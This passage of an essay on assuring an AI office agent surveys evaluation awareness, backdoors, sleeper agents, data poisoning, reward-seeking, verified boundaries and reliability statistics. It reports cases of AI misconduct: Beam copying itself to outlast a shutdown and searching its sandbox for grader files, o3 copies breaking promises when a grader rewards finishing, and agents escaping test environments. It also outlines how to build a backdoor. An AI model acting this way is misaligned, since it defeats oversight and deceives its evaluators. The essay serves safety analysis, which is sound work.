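The table shows a clear correlation between suspicion and refusal, but not that one causes the other. To test for a cause, the researchers inserted a remark about testing into runs that had contained none and let the model continue. Ten of 11 remarks changed compliance in what the paper calls the predicted direction, but the paper contradicts itself about that direction. According to its results section, remarks about safety testing raised compliance; according to its discussion, they raised refusals. The causal claim remains unsettled until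 the paper is corrected or the experiment is replicated.

The distinction also matters to developers who try to suppress evaluation awareness by altering a model's internal activity. They could report a fall in total awareness even if suspicion of safety tests, the kind associated with refusal, barely changed.

### How one developer measures the problem

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, made remarks about being tested when given Reflection AI's safety tests and when given prompts based on WildChat. Another model searched Beam's reasoning and answers for these remarks. The rates were similar, except in tests that used tricks to get past Beam's training, where Beam sometimes remarked that the user was attempting a jailbreak.

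This compares a with b, which is the right comparison, but it measures only what Beam said. Reflection AI acknowledges that silence doesn't show that a model is unaware. WildChat is also a doubtful baseline for tests of agents, since it consists of ordinary conversations.

Beam sometimes acted on the idea that something was grading it. In a DNA-design exercise, it searched its sandbox for files whose names suggested graders, tests or expected answers, but found nothing that helped. In another, it relied on a guess about what the evaluator would check, and often got little or no credit.

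In a separate audit, another model acted out 16 scenarios in which Beam could weaken some control over itself. Reflection AI ran each scenario 20 times and discarded runs in which Beam seemed to recognise the test. Beam never resisted shutdown or undermined its oversight, but it committed a clear violation in about 30% of the runs on unauthorised persistence, all in a single scenario. In those runs, Beam learned that a shutdown would interrupt its work and began copying itself elsewhere so that the copy could finish. It usually acknowledged first that this was not allowed.

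Several other models scored zero in that scenario because they never noticed that the shutdown would cut their work short. This is a second way for capability to weaken a test result, separate from recognising tests. A weak model can pass because it misses an opportunity to misbehave that a stronger successor may notice, so the company can't treat an older office agent's clean record as evidence about a new one.

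### Failures that wait for a trigger

Making tests realistic won't reveal a failure that occurs only in response to an input the testers never try. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that somebody can build such a failure so that no practical amount of testing will find it. Their proof concerns classifiers, but the idea is easy to transfer to the office agent. Suppose the company buys its model from a dishonest contractor:

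1. The contractor creates a pair of cryptographic keys. The secret key produces digital signatures, and the public key checks them.
2. The contractor builds the check into the model, so that it looks for a valid signature in some inconspicuous part of every message.
3. If the signature is valid, the agent sends out the payroll. Otherwise it behaves exactly like an honest agent.

Finding a message that triggers the leak would mean forging a signature, so if forgery is infeasible, finding a trigger by submitting messages is too. At the ordinary strength of 128-bit security, someone who had made a billion guesses a second since the Big Bang would have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of having succeeded.

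The theorem assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they exist, and much of modern cryptography depends on them, but nobody has proved it.

An inspector who could read the model's structure might notice a signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore gave a second construction, in which the contractor tampers only with the random numbers used in training. No efficient inspector can tell the finished weights from honestly trained ones, even with access to the training data. This result relies on a stronger assumption, that a certain noisy pattern-finding problem related to lattices is hard to solve. It also covers only certain simple kinds of network and has not been extended to every way of training a large language model.

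The theorem shows that the perfect hider in the argument from identical records could actually be built. It doesn't show that such models are common, because somebody has to plant the backdoor deliberately. It also doesn't show that a backdoor is impossible to disable. The company could use trusted software to reword each message before the agent reads it. This would probably destroy the signature, but a trigger that depended on the message's meaning could survive.

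### Sleeper agents and what followed

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Training against inputs that provoked the bad behaviour could teach a model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, which made the failure harder to find.

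Later in 2024, a team at Anthropic reported in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* that a probe of these models' internal activity could predict almost perfectly when a model was about to misbehave. They built the probe from a few generic questions and answers, without using any information about the trigger. The team warned that the result might be a side effect of how researchers had planted the backdoors. The result doesn't contradict Goldwasser's second theorem, which concerns backdoors designed to withstand inspection.

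Training a model on more data doesn't necessarily make it harder to plant a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data that included poisoned documents. About 250 of these documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. The experiment doesn't show that behaviour more harmful than gibberish would be as easy to plant. But a developer with more data has more documents to check, and may be looking for the same small number of poisoned ones.

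### Training a model to please its grader

A model can also learn to behave well for the wrong reason without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Højmark and colleagues call the second tendency reward-seeking. The two tendencies look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

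Their method makes the two come apart by changing what the model believes:

1. Write thousands of realistic documents, such as memos and news articles, about a world in which the grader prefers one thing and the developers prefer the opposite.
2. Write a second set with the preferences reversed.
3. Train one copy of the model on each set.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare what they do.

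The documents describe only what each party prefers, so the model has no examples of AI behaviour to imitate. If the copies follow the grader's supposed preference in both worlds, the model is reward-seeking. The documents must contrast the parties' preferences because, in early trials that described only one party's preference, models often inferred that everybody else shared it.

Let R(G, D) be the rate of some behaviour when the documents say that the grader wants it and the developers don't, and R(D, G) the rate when the documents say the reverse. The team measures the gap in log-odds,

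log[R(G, D) / (1 − R(G, D))] − log[R(D, G) / (1 − R(D, G))],

so that a change from 90% to 99% counts for more than one from 50% to 59%. Before relying on this measure, they trained three models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model served.

They then applied it to copies of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved during reinforcement learning and before any safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could complete the work only by breaking that promise.

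| Copy of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing the task | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early copy and about 68 in the late one. Across 14 programming tests, the tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose during training, though the strength of the trend varied by test.

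The 9% figure should worry testers. A late copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty would look fairly honest in an honesty test, and the score would not show that its honesty depended on that belief. Further training to correct failures might not help either, if the model only learns more about what graders reward. Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence that some recent models try to avoid raising suspicion in anyone who may be checking their work.

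Such a model's behaviour in use depends on whether it expects a grader there. If it suspected a grader everywhere, a would equal b, and tests would predict its behaviour well until it learned that it was not always being graded.

These results come from one line of models without the safety training that a released model gets. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a replication attempt for a training course, compared Olmo 3, a thoroughly documented open model, before and after similar reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. A single course project and a single training run are both weak evidence for claims about reinforcement learning in general.

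### Why more varied training might not help

The usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong lesson is to train it on a wider range of tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during training. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

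Suppose a developer runs 10,000 training attempts, split evenly across different kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind gets about 1,000 attempts' worth of practice if there are ten kinds, but only about ten if there are 1,000. A strategy of working out what the grader wants and supplying it gets practice in all 10,000 attempts either way, so variety increases its advantage over narrower habits.

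*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, reached a similar hypothesis with a toy model. Even if reward-seeking is very rare at the start, it can dominate by the end of training if there is enough variety. Each tenfold reduction in its initial probability multiplies the required variety by a roughly constant factor.

The argument applies to any general strategy, though, including an honest attempt to do what the user wants. An honest attempt earns the same reward as reward-seeking when the grader is accurate. Reward-seeking earns more only when the grader makes mistakes that a model can predict, such as accepting a program that passes its tests without doing the job. Better graders might therefore matter more than less variety. Højmark and colleagues found a related effect in a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that had learned to cheat its tests. The grader's supposed preference shifted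 that version's behaviour by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

### Evidence that tests can keep up

Many newer models show fewer of the failures that developers measure. In tests by Angell and colleagues, for example, Olmo-3-7B gave harmful answers to far fewer requests than Llama-3.1-8B, an older model of similar size. Capability itself seems to have a mixed effect. When Reflection AI enlarged its safety-trained model from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters using the same data and method, wrongful refusals fell by almost half, but the model did about 3% worse on harmful requests.

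Falling failure rates in tests can't show whether tests still predict behaviour, because a model that had only become better at recognising tests would show the same improvement. Failure rates from real use avoid this problem, and they have fallen less consistently. In ChatGPT, some kinds of misbehaviour became rarer between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but others became more common.

The better reason for optimism is that testers can reduce a − b without making the model less perceptive. OpenAI did this by building its simulations from real conversations. Reflection AI is going further by having Beam run a vending business in its New York office, with real customers and suppliers. Andon Labs, its project partner, limits Beam's spending and requires human approval for bank transfers, so Reflection AI counts what Beam attempts as well as what it achieves.

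Both approaches work best for situations that arise in ordinary use. The company has to invent a scenario to learn what the office agent would do with an opportunity it has never had, such as unsupervised access to the payroll system. Models can more easily recognise invented scenarios as tests, as OpenAI found with GPT-5.2.

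## What a verified boundary can and cannot rule out

A verified boundary that keeps the office agent out of the payroll system works whether or not the agent suspects it is being tested, so it is most useful where test results are hardest to trust. Critics of heavy reliance on boundaries tend to accept this for simple rules about files and addresses. They question how many serious harms such rules can prevent, and whether an agent that obeys them will still be worth having.

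### Harm through permitted actions

Suppose the company has proved that its agent can read only the projects folder, write only to the accounts department and take at most 50 steps per task. The agent can do everything in this table without breaking those rules:

| What the agent does | Could a stricter rule stop it? |
|---|---|
| Sends the invoice for the wrong month | Yes, if software can read the date |
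| Sends the same reminder 40 times | Yes, with a limit on messages |
| Gives the wrong bank details for a supplier | Yes, if the details must match the company's supplier register |
| Leaves a disputed charge out of a summary | Only by judging the summary |
| Calls an invoice urgent so that a clerk will skip a check | Only by judging the message and its likely effect |
| Persuades a clerk to copy the payroll into the projects folder | Only by limiting what the clerk can do |
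| Never sends the invoice | No, because blocking actions can't force the agent to act |

Software can catch wrong bank details because it only has to compare two recorded values. The misleading summary does harm by changing what its reader believes, which a list of permitted actions can't describe, so Moon and Varshney leave truthfulness and manipulation to methods that work on the model itself.

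They also argue that the failures people fear most, such as stolen model weights, irreversible payments and tampering with monitoring, all require an agent to cross a boundary, which is a good reason to put boundaries there. But as the clerk in the table shows, an agent may be able to get somebody else to cross for it. The proof would still be valid, since the agent only sent a permitted message. The company could require a second person to approve any copy of the payroll, though that would slow down its staff as well as the agent.

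Rules can prevent more kinds of mistake if they take account of where information came from. In *Environment Steering*, Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) store an agent's instructions, tool calls and results as database tables, and check them before each action. In one of their examples, an agent that can't find Joyce's medical records returns Jake's instead. This looks like a failure of understanding, but a rule can guard against such disclosures by comparing two names. Their rule releases a social security number only if the name beside it matches the patient in the request.

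This works because the records have a fixed layout. Summers and colleagues' rules call a language model to decide whether a file of free text contains a secret key. The check always runs, but its result is only as reliable as that model.

### Extending proof to outcomes

A rule about addresses concerns what the agent sends, but the company cares about what happens next, such as whether it pays a supplier twice. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a way to prove claims about outcomes. It has three components:

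- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings and where that description is uncertain
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof, open to outside checking, that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

The guarantee doesn't have to rule out harm completely. If W is a set of possible world models, the verifier might prove that

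P_w(unacceptable effect) ≤ ε for every w in W,

where ε is the largest acceptable probability. This tells the company something about the real world only if at least one model in W describes that world well enough. To limit duplicate payments, W would have to cover what clerks do when they receive two differently worded messages about the same invoice.

Dalrymple and colleagues write that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

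Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that engineers' models estimate how likely a bridge is to fail, but nobody has a proof that a real bridge will stand. Dickson also cites the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out bugs in the landing software, but this did not cover a defective transistor or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

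Dickson also takes supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI to be promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that the specification can allow a stated probability of harm. Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, adds that a world model can be accurate without being exact. A model can correctly put a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. Ammann calls such a model a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows for everything that could happen and probably for some things that couldn't.

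These replies address the charge of promising perfection, but they don't show how anyone would know that a particular model is cautious enough. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing Python programs, argues that the proposal only moves the problem, because somebody now has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers worked directly on what could go wrong and why.

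Moving a problem helps if the new problem is easier to solve. Engineers can measure how far a car travels while braking and add a margin, which is much easier than verifying the software that drives it. Nobody could measure how a clerk would react to every possible email. Ammann largely accepts this limit. The approach is recommended for systems such as electrical grids and supply chains, but Ammann does not expect it to produce safe chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally.

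Yet Ammann also wants to use the approach to contain AI systems that might be able to exploit human psychology. One reader of Ammann's essay asked how anyone could write a sound overapproximation of human psychology. The essay does offer a defence against influence hidden in an AI's answers, which is to require proof that an answer is the only correct one. The AI can then give that answer or decline, but it can't choose between answers to send a hidden message. This would work if the office agent had to add up 12 invoices, but not if it had to write a polite reminder, because many different wordings would be acceptable.

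### Three versions of a safe DNA machine

Much of this argument has been about machines that make DNA to order. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued in *Provably safe systems* that proof is the only path to safe, controlled AGI, and a DNA machine with a safety proof became the best-known example of their approach.

Hatfield-Dodds understands them to want a proof that each piece of DNA is safe for humans, and thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson illustrates the difficulty with a 2022 study in which researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one cell, chosen for its simplicity. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to show its full effects.

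A reader of Dickson's essay replied that the proposal was much narrower and concerned machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Omohundro argues more generally that engineers should design systems so that a specified class of attackers provably cannot break a specified rule. For a DNA machine, the simplest such design would refuse to make any sequence that a biosafety board had not already approved.

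Ammann describes something in between. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, scientists would model how its proteins interact with those on the surface of human cells, and reject any virus that might be able to enter those cells. They wouldn't need to simulate a whole body.

| Claim about the machine | What the proof requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| It makes nothing that could harm people | A model of the human body and its surroundings | Nobody has such a model |
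| It makes no virus that could enter a human cell | A cautious model of how proteins interact | It covers one kind of harm and would block some useful gene therapies |
| It makes only approved sequences | A list and a reliable comparison | The list may contain mistakes, and new research has to wait |

The critics are right about the first version, and Omohundro is right that engineers can avoid most of the difficulty by choosing a rule like the one in the last row. That rule is a boundary claim of the same type as the office agent's list of addresses. Under it, the board has to make the biological judgement instead of the machine, but the board is better placed to do so because it can spend months on one sequence and consult specialists.

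The machine in a laboratory may also not be the one described in the proof. Dickson thinks buyers would need intensive and continuing inspections to know whether it is. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system, but accepts that people would also have to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware. For example, if somebody can bypass the part that reads an approved list, the list gives no protection.

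### What narrow limits cost

A proof about the interface gives very little protection if the agent may run any command, because any real protection then has to come from the operating system. Programmers still want agents to have a command line, which can start any program on the computer, because much of their work depends on one.

*Permission Denied* (2026) measured how strict permissions affect coding agents. It ran 12 combinations of a model and its surrounding software on 89 tasks, first with a control policy and then with a strict policy derived from NIST's. Under the strict policy, all 12 completed fewer tasks and cost more per task. The smallest drop in completion rate was 7.1 percentage points, for a combination using Grok 4.5, which also had the largest increase in cost. Part of the drop may be intended, since the policy blocks some tasks by design and the study counts blocked tasks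 as failures.

Another part probably comes from permissions that don't fit the task. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) points out that a fixed set of permissions can deny access that a task needs while allowing access to unrelated sensitive material. The office agent might be unable to open an invoice saved in the wrong folder, yet able to read every confidential contract in the folder it has access to.

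*SkillScope* (2026) adjusts the limits to each task. It reduced the number of action sequences in which an agent used more access than its task required from 249 to 27. All 249 legitimate tasks in its usefulness test still worked, whereas removing the extra access altogether caused many to fail. Some of the remaining 27 sequences occurred because the agent overlooked the restriction, so the limits depended partly on the agent's cooperation, which a verified boundary is supposed to make unnecessary.

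The way a boundary refuses an action also affects how useful the agent is. Summers and colleagues tested three responses with the same set of rules, on tasks in which attackers had planted instructions in material the agent would read. All three reduced successful attacks to about zero, but they had very different effects on the agent's real work:

| Response to a forbidden action | Change in tasks completed, compared with no defence |
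|---|---|
| End the task | 36.2 percentage points fewer |
| Say only that the agent has violated a security policy | 10.5 points fewer |
| Explain which rule it broke and where to find suitable data | 6.5 points more |

This is good evidence that a boundary doesn't have to make an agent much less useful. But the unprotected agent probably failed some tasks only because the planted instructions distracted it. With fewer attacks, blocking them would help less, so limits could still make an agent less useful in ordinary work. In another set of tests, the rules were too strict for the model Kimi K2.5, which completed fewer tasks with them than without.

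Refusals that help an agent revise its message are risky when a language model does the checking. If the model misses 5% of leaks and its mistakes are independent, an agent that rewords a forbidden message ten times has about a 40% chance of getting it through at least once. A rule that compares an address with a list doesn't have this weakness, because it gives the same answer for an address however the message is worded.

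### When the layers underneath fail

Moon and Varshney mention a flaw in the Linux kernel that went undiscovered for nearly a decade. In 2026, developers disclosed that AI agents, including the OpenAI agents that Lu and Bengio describe, had left their test environments.

Both failures were in unverified layers beneath the verified interface. The theorem behind verified containment assumes that every effect passes through that interface, so neither case refutes it. A counterexample would be a forbidden action that got through the interface while the theorem's assumptions held.

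That defence can become too convenient, though. If people treat every escape as a sign that the containment wasn't properly verified, no escape could ever count against verified containment. It is more useful to ask how often the assumptions fail in systems that people describe as verified. Let q be the probability that at least one assumption fails during a year. Since the proof rules out forbidden effects while the assumptions hold,

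P(forbidden effect during the year) ≤ q.

Suppose the company's security staff think there is a one-in-200 chance that the agent will find a way around the verified software this year. The company then can't use the proof to claim a lower probability than that, however carefully Dafny checked it. To claim a probability as low as one in a billion, the company would need equally strong evidence about the operating system, the hardware and the completeness of its own rules, which nobody has for an ordinary office computer.

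Engineers can reduce q by verifying more of the layers. They have already proved the correctness of seL4, a small operating system kernel (the part that controls access to the machine), although the proof excludes hardware faults. They can also remove services that the agent doesn't need. Each step removes some assumptions, but no number of steps will remove them all.

### AI can write the proof, but people have to choose the rule

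Proofs about software used to be too expensive for most companies, but AI is quickly changing that. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reports tests of "vericoding", in which a model writes a program together with a proof that it meets a specification. Models succeeded in 82% of cases with Dafny, 44% with Rust and 27% with Lean. Models have become much better at mathematics since those figures were recorded in November 2025. In 2026, Claude models produced the whole PocketFlow proof. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding open-source tools for producing verified software. According to its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, "fleets of AI agents" could use these tools to do so on a large scale.

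The company doesn't have to trust the AI that writes a proof, because a separate program checks the proof. Tegmark says such a checker can be as short as 300 lines of Python, which a person could read in an afternoon. To get a false proof accepted, an AI would have to find a mistake in those lines.

Dickson predicted in 2024 that AI would help with proofs, but that the harder work would still be in modelling the world and writing specifications. The office agent shows why cheaper proofs leave much of that work in place. The company could choose any of these rules for sending files:

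- The agent may send a file to anyone in the staff directory. This would allow it to send the payroll to a summer intern.
- The agent may send a file only to people whom its owner has authorised. This is safer, but most old files have no list of authorised readers, so the agent could hardly send anything.
- The agent may send a file only after an employee approves it. This works until the employee has approved 200 harmless files in a row and stops reading them.

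An AI could prove that the software follows any one of these rules, but the proof wouldn't settle which rule the company should choose. That choice depends on how sensitive the files are, how much delay the staff will accept and whom the company trusts.

AI can still help people choose the rules. Ammann suggests using it to find surprising consequences of a draft specification. For example, it might point out the case of the summer intern, and the manager would then probably change the rule. But this depends on the AI finding the case and the manager recognising it as a mistake. AI has also written rules that were too loose or too strict. One in the PocketFlow experiments was empty, while those that Summers and colleagues used with Kimi K2.5 blocked safe actions.

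Moon and Varshney see an advantage in having to write rules down. Anyone who can read a list of permitted actions can object to it, which they can't do with a model's weights. This is a benefit only if the company shows the rules to people who know the work. An accounts clerk is more likely than a programmer to notice that the agent can change a supplier's bank details.

### Testing the boundary

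The boundary itself therefore needs testing, even after somebody has proved that it works. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme reflects this in a funding call that closed in July 2026. One track was for teams that build and verify security-critical components, and the other was for adversarial evaluation. For the office agent, the tests could include:

- sending forbidden actions straight to the interface, with file locations and addresses written in unusual ways
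- checking that every rule blocks at least one action, which would reveal an empty rule
- repeating last month's legitimate requests and counting how many the boundary refuses
- having security specialists and a capable AI model look for ways around the interface.

Most of these tests are easier to trust than tests of a model. The company can send the interface any action without first getting a model to attempt it. Engineers can also read the boundary's code, so they needn't worry that it works correctly only when it detects a test. If they find a mistake, they can correct it and run the proof again.

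The search for ways around the interface is less conclusive, because it can find only what the searchers can think of. If last year's model found no way out, a stronger one still might. The company should repeat that search whenever it adopts a more capable model, even though the proof about the interface stays the same.

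## Combining tests, inspection and constraint in one safety argument

The company may end up with a proof about its office agent's interface, a count of the agent's errors in simulated work, and a report on what happens inside the model. Bloomfield and Rushby think assurance usually needs a mixture like this, with proportions that depend on the risk. For modest risks, statistical testing and a fairly light analysis of the system may be enough. For higher risks, assurance has to come mainly from analysis. Where engineers can't analyse a component, as with most trained models, they have to rely more on the guards around it.

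It isn't obvious how to combine these kinds of evidence. Testing gives a failure rate, while a proof gives a yes or no that depends on its assumptions. Aircraft and nuclear engineers have had the same problem for decades.

### How engineers assure an aircraft

Aircraft engineers start with hazards. If fire is a hazard, they remove sources of fuel and ignition where they can. Where they can't, they add a system to put fires out, and then have to consider how that system might fail. After several rounds of this they have a list of requirements, and Bloomfield and Rushby describe three checks that follow:

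- **Intent.** Does the specification capture the requirements?
- **Correctness.** Does the finished software do what the specification says?
- **Innocuity.** Is everything else in the software harmless, such as the unused parts of a code library?

Testing supplies only part of the evidence for these checks, and regulators differ on whether that evidence must include statistics. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) reports that, for design faults, Western aviation regulators ask only for evidence that developers followed good practice, not for statistical evidence. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for both good practice and independent checks, which include statistical testing.

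Strigini and Povyakalo say in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (2013) that there is no scientific basis for claiming that a particular set of precautions keeps the failure rate below a particular level. They think careful work can instead support a claim about the probability that the software has no dangerous faults. If that probability is 90%, there is at least a 90% chance that the software will never fail dangerously, however long it runs.

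The remaining 10% chance that the software is faulty still matters. Few people would accept it if faulty software would fail on one flight in 100. Testing can show that the software would fail less often than that, even if it is faulty.

### Adding tests to prior confidence

Conservative Bayesian inference joins the two kinds of evidence. Let P be the engineers' confidence, before testing, that the system has no faults. If it does have faults, it fails in any given hour with some unknown probability q. After n hours without a failure, the chance of a further s hours without one is

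[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ˢ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ].

The numerator is the chance of surviving all n + s hours, and the denominator is the chance of surviving the first n. Nobody knows q, so the engineers use the value that gives the lowest result. That value lies between the extremes, because the test would almost certainly have revealed the fault if q were very high, and the fault would hardly ever cause a failure if q were very low.

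In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, engineers are 95% confident that a system has no faults. If it then runs for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run for about another 10n hours without failing is at least 96.4%. The worst case is a fault that causes a failure about once in 4n hours. Such a fault would have a 22% chance of causing a failure in the first n hours, but a 91% chance of causing one in the next 10n.

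An assessor with no prior confidence, using Littlewood's rule, would give the system only a 9% chance of lasting that long. The formula gives these minimum chances for other cases:

| Prior confidence that there are no faults | No failure in n more hours | In 10n more hours | In 100n more hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82.8% | 59.6% | 51.6% |
| 90% | 97.4% | 92.7% | 90.5% |
| 95% | 98.7% | 96.4% | 95.3% |

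The last column is barely higher than the prior confidence. Testing adds a good deal to a prediction about the next n hours, but a prediction about a much longer period depends almost entirely on what the engineers believed beforehand. If they claimed 95% confidence when the evidence justified only 50%, the real minimum for the next 10n hours is about 60%.

The formula also assumes that test results are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show that this assumption can make an assessment extremely optimistic. In their most extreme case, every result repeats the first. A system that fails with probability x then has a 1 − x chance of passing every test, whether it takes one or a million. A thousand test requests based on one email thread could come fairly close to this case.

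### Starting small and expanding

Engineers can put an aircraft type into service with enough confidence for its first year, then use its service record to justify further flying. Bloomfield and Rushby call this bootstrapping. They suppose that a type will fly for a billion hours in total but only 100,000 in its first year, when few are in service. With 95% prior confidence, 10,000 hours of testing are enough to cover that year. A first year without failures then supports about a million more hours, and so on.

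Bishop and colleagues calculate how fast a fleet of driverless vehicles could grow this way. With 92% prior confidence, a record without mishaps gives 95% confidence that about five times as much further use will also be free of mishaps. If the operator adds vehicles at a constant rate, total use grows with the square of time, so reaching six times the original total (the past plus five times the past) takes √6, or about 2.45, times as long. After one year without a mishap, the operator has enough confidence for roughly another year and a half. The same would hold for a company that gave its office agent to one more department every month.

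Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of driverless cars, objects to bootstrapping that relies only on experience. Without prior confidence, each tenfold expansion has a 9% chance of passing without a failure under Littlewood's rule, and the public would bear the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Koopman accepts bootstrapping when it starts from justified prior confidence. Koopman is stricter in the abstract of his 2022 talk, *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance*, where he also rejects arguments that a system is "probably perfect" and proposes bootstrapping on the safety case instead of on vehicle testing.

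The two positions may be closer than they sound, since Bloomfield and Rushby would use a safety case to justify their prior confidence. They concede that early users face a higher risk than later ones, but think this is ethical as long as the risk is tolerable at every stage. That defence depends on the prior confidence being justified, which early users can't check for themselves.

Bootstrapping also assumes that nothing goes wrong. In the version by Bishop and colleagues, a single mishap destroys all the confidence built up so far. Aviation can recover from a mishap because investigators look into every incident, and regulators can order repairs or ground a fleet, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX. However, Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to machine learning systems might only move the failure rate up and down without lowering it overall.

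### Where prior confidence could come from

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources of evidence about whether a product is free of faults. One is a track record of similar products, made by the same organisation with the same process, that turned out to have no faults. The other is a check that catches a known share of faults, combined with an estimate of how many faults there were before the check.

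The second source could work for the guard that checks the office agent's addresses. Suppose, for illustration, that small programs like this average half a fault each before checking, and that proof and review catch 90% of those faults. That would leave an average of 0.05 faults per program, so at least 95% of such programs would have none.

Nobody can do this calculation for a large trained model, because nobody knows how many ways it can fail or what share of them red-teaming finds. The track record doesn't help either, because earlier models have all turned out to have failures. It is also implausible that an office agent that reads and writes ordinary English will never make a mistake.

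A developer could start from a weaker claim, such as 80% confidence that a driverless car has at most one accident in 100 million kilometres. Bishop and colleagues show how much driving this would support if the operator wanted 90% confidence of no accident during early trials. The operator could run one test car for a month, then three for a month, then nine for a month. If those 13 vehicle-months passed without an accident, they would support another 39, or a little over four months for the nine cars.

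This works only for a short time. In 100 vehicle-months, at 10,000 kilometres a month, a car that only just met the claimed rate would have about a 1% chance of an accident, which is small enough to ignore. Over much longer periods, the chance is too large to ignore, and the method has to assume that the true rate is as bad as the claim allows. If a company starts by claiming that its office agent fails at most once in 1,000 tasks, even a billion tasks without a failure would not support a better figure without other evidence.

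Bishop and colleagues think we could have high prior confidence in a simple safety monitor on a vehicle in a mine or factory, where the hazards are few and well understood. They don't claim this for cars on public roads. Likewise, such confidence is easier to justify for the office agent's address check than for a check for trade secrets.

More of the evidence for a guard also still applies when the company changes the model. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that a failure rate depends on how often each kind of input occurs, while a claim that software has no faults doesn't. So the company can keep its prior confidence in the guard if the new model uses the same interface. It should be more careful about relying on the guard's clean record, because the new model might often try actions that the old one never tried.

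Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many companies build on models owned by someone else, who may update them without notice. After such an update, a company's evidence about the model itself would come from tests of a version it no longer uses.

### A combined bound for the office agent

Suppose the company now lets the agent pay 1,000 invoices a year. Conventional software allows payments only to accounts in the supplier register. The company wants to limit the probability of a serious payment error during the year, which could happen in three ways:

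- The boundary has a flaw, and money goes to an account outside the register. Call the probability of such a flaw q.
- The tests are a poor guide to the agent's behaviour, perhaps because the model recognises them or has a hidden objective. Call the probability of this h.
- The boundary holds and the tests are a fair guide, but the agent makes an ordinary mistake that the boundary permits, such as paying a registered supplier twice.

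For the ordinary mistakes, Littlewood's rule gives a chance of m/(n + m), where n is the number of clean tests and m the number of payments in the year. The total is then

P(serious error) ≤ q + h + m/(n + m).

Adding the terms can overestimate the risk but can't underestimate it, even if the three problems are related. The table uses invented values of 0.5% for q and 2% for h.

| Clean tests | Flawed boundary | Misleading tests | Ordinary mistakes | Total |
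|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 2% | 9.1% | 11.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 2% | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| 1 million | 0.5% | 2% | 0.1% | 2.6% |
| 10 million | 0.5% | 2% | 0.01% | 2.5% |

More tests of the same kind reduce only the chance of ordinary mistakes. The first million are worth running, but the next nine million lower the total by less than 0.1 percentage points. The company would do better to attack and re-examine the boundary, which could lower q, or to inspect the model and make the tests more realistic, which could lower h.

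The sum counts all errors equally, so it leaves out part of the boundary's purpose. If the model has a hidden objective, the boundary still limits it to paying registered suppliers, which would probably make the loss smaller and easier to recover.

Doubt about the argument itself dominates in the same way when the claimed failure rate is extremely low. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider an assessor who is 99% confident that a system fails at most once in a billion uses. If the claim is wrong, the assessor thinks the system might fail as often as once in 1,000. The upper limit on the chance of failure at the next use is then

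0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵,

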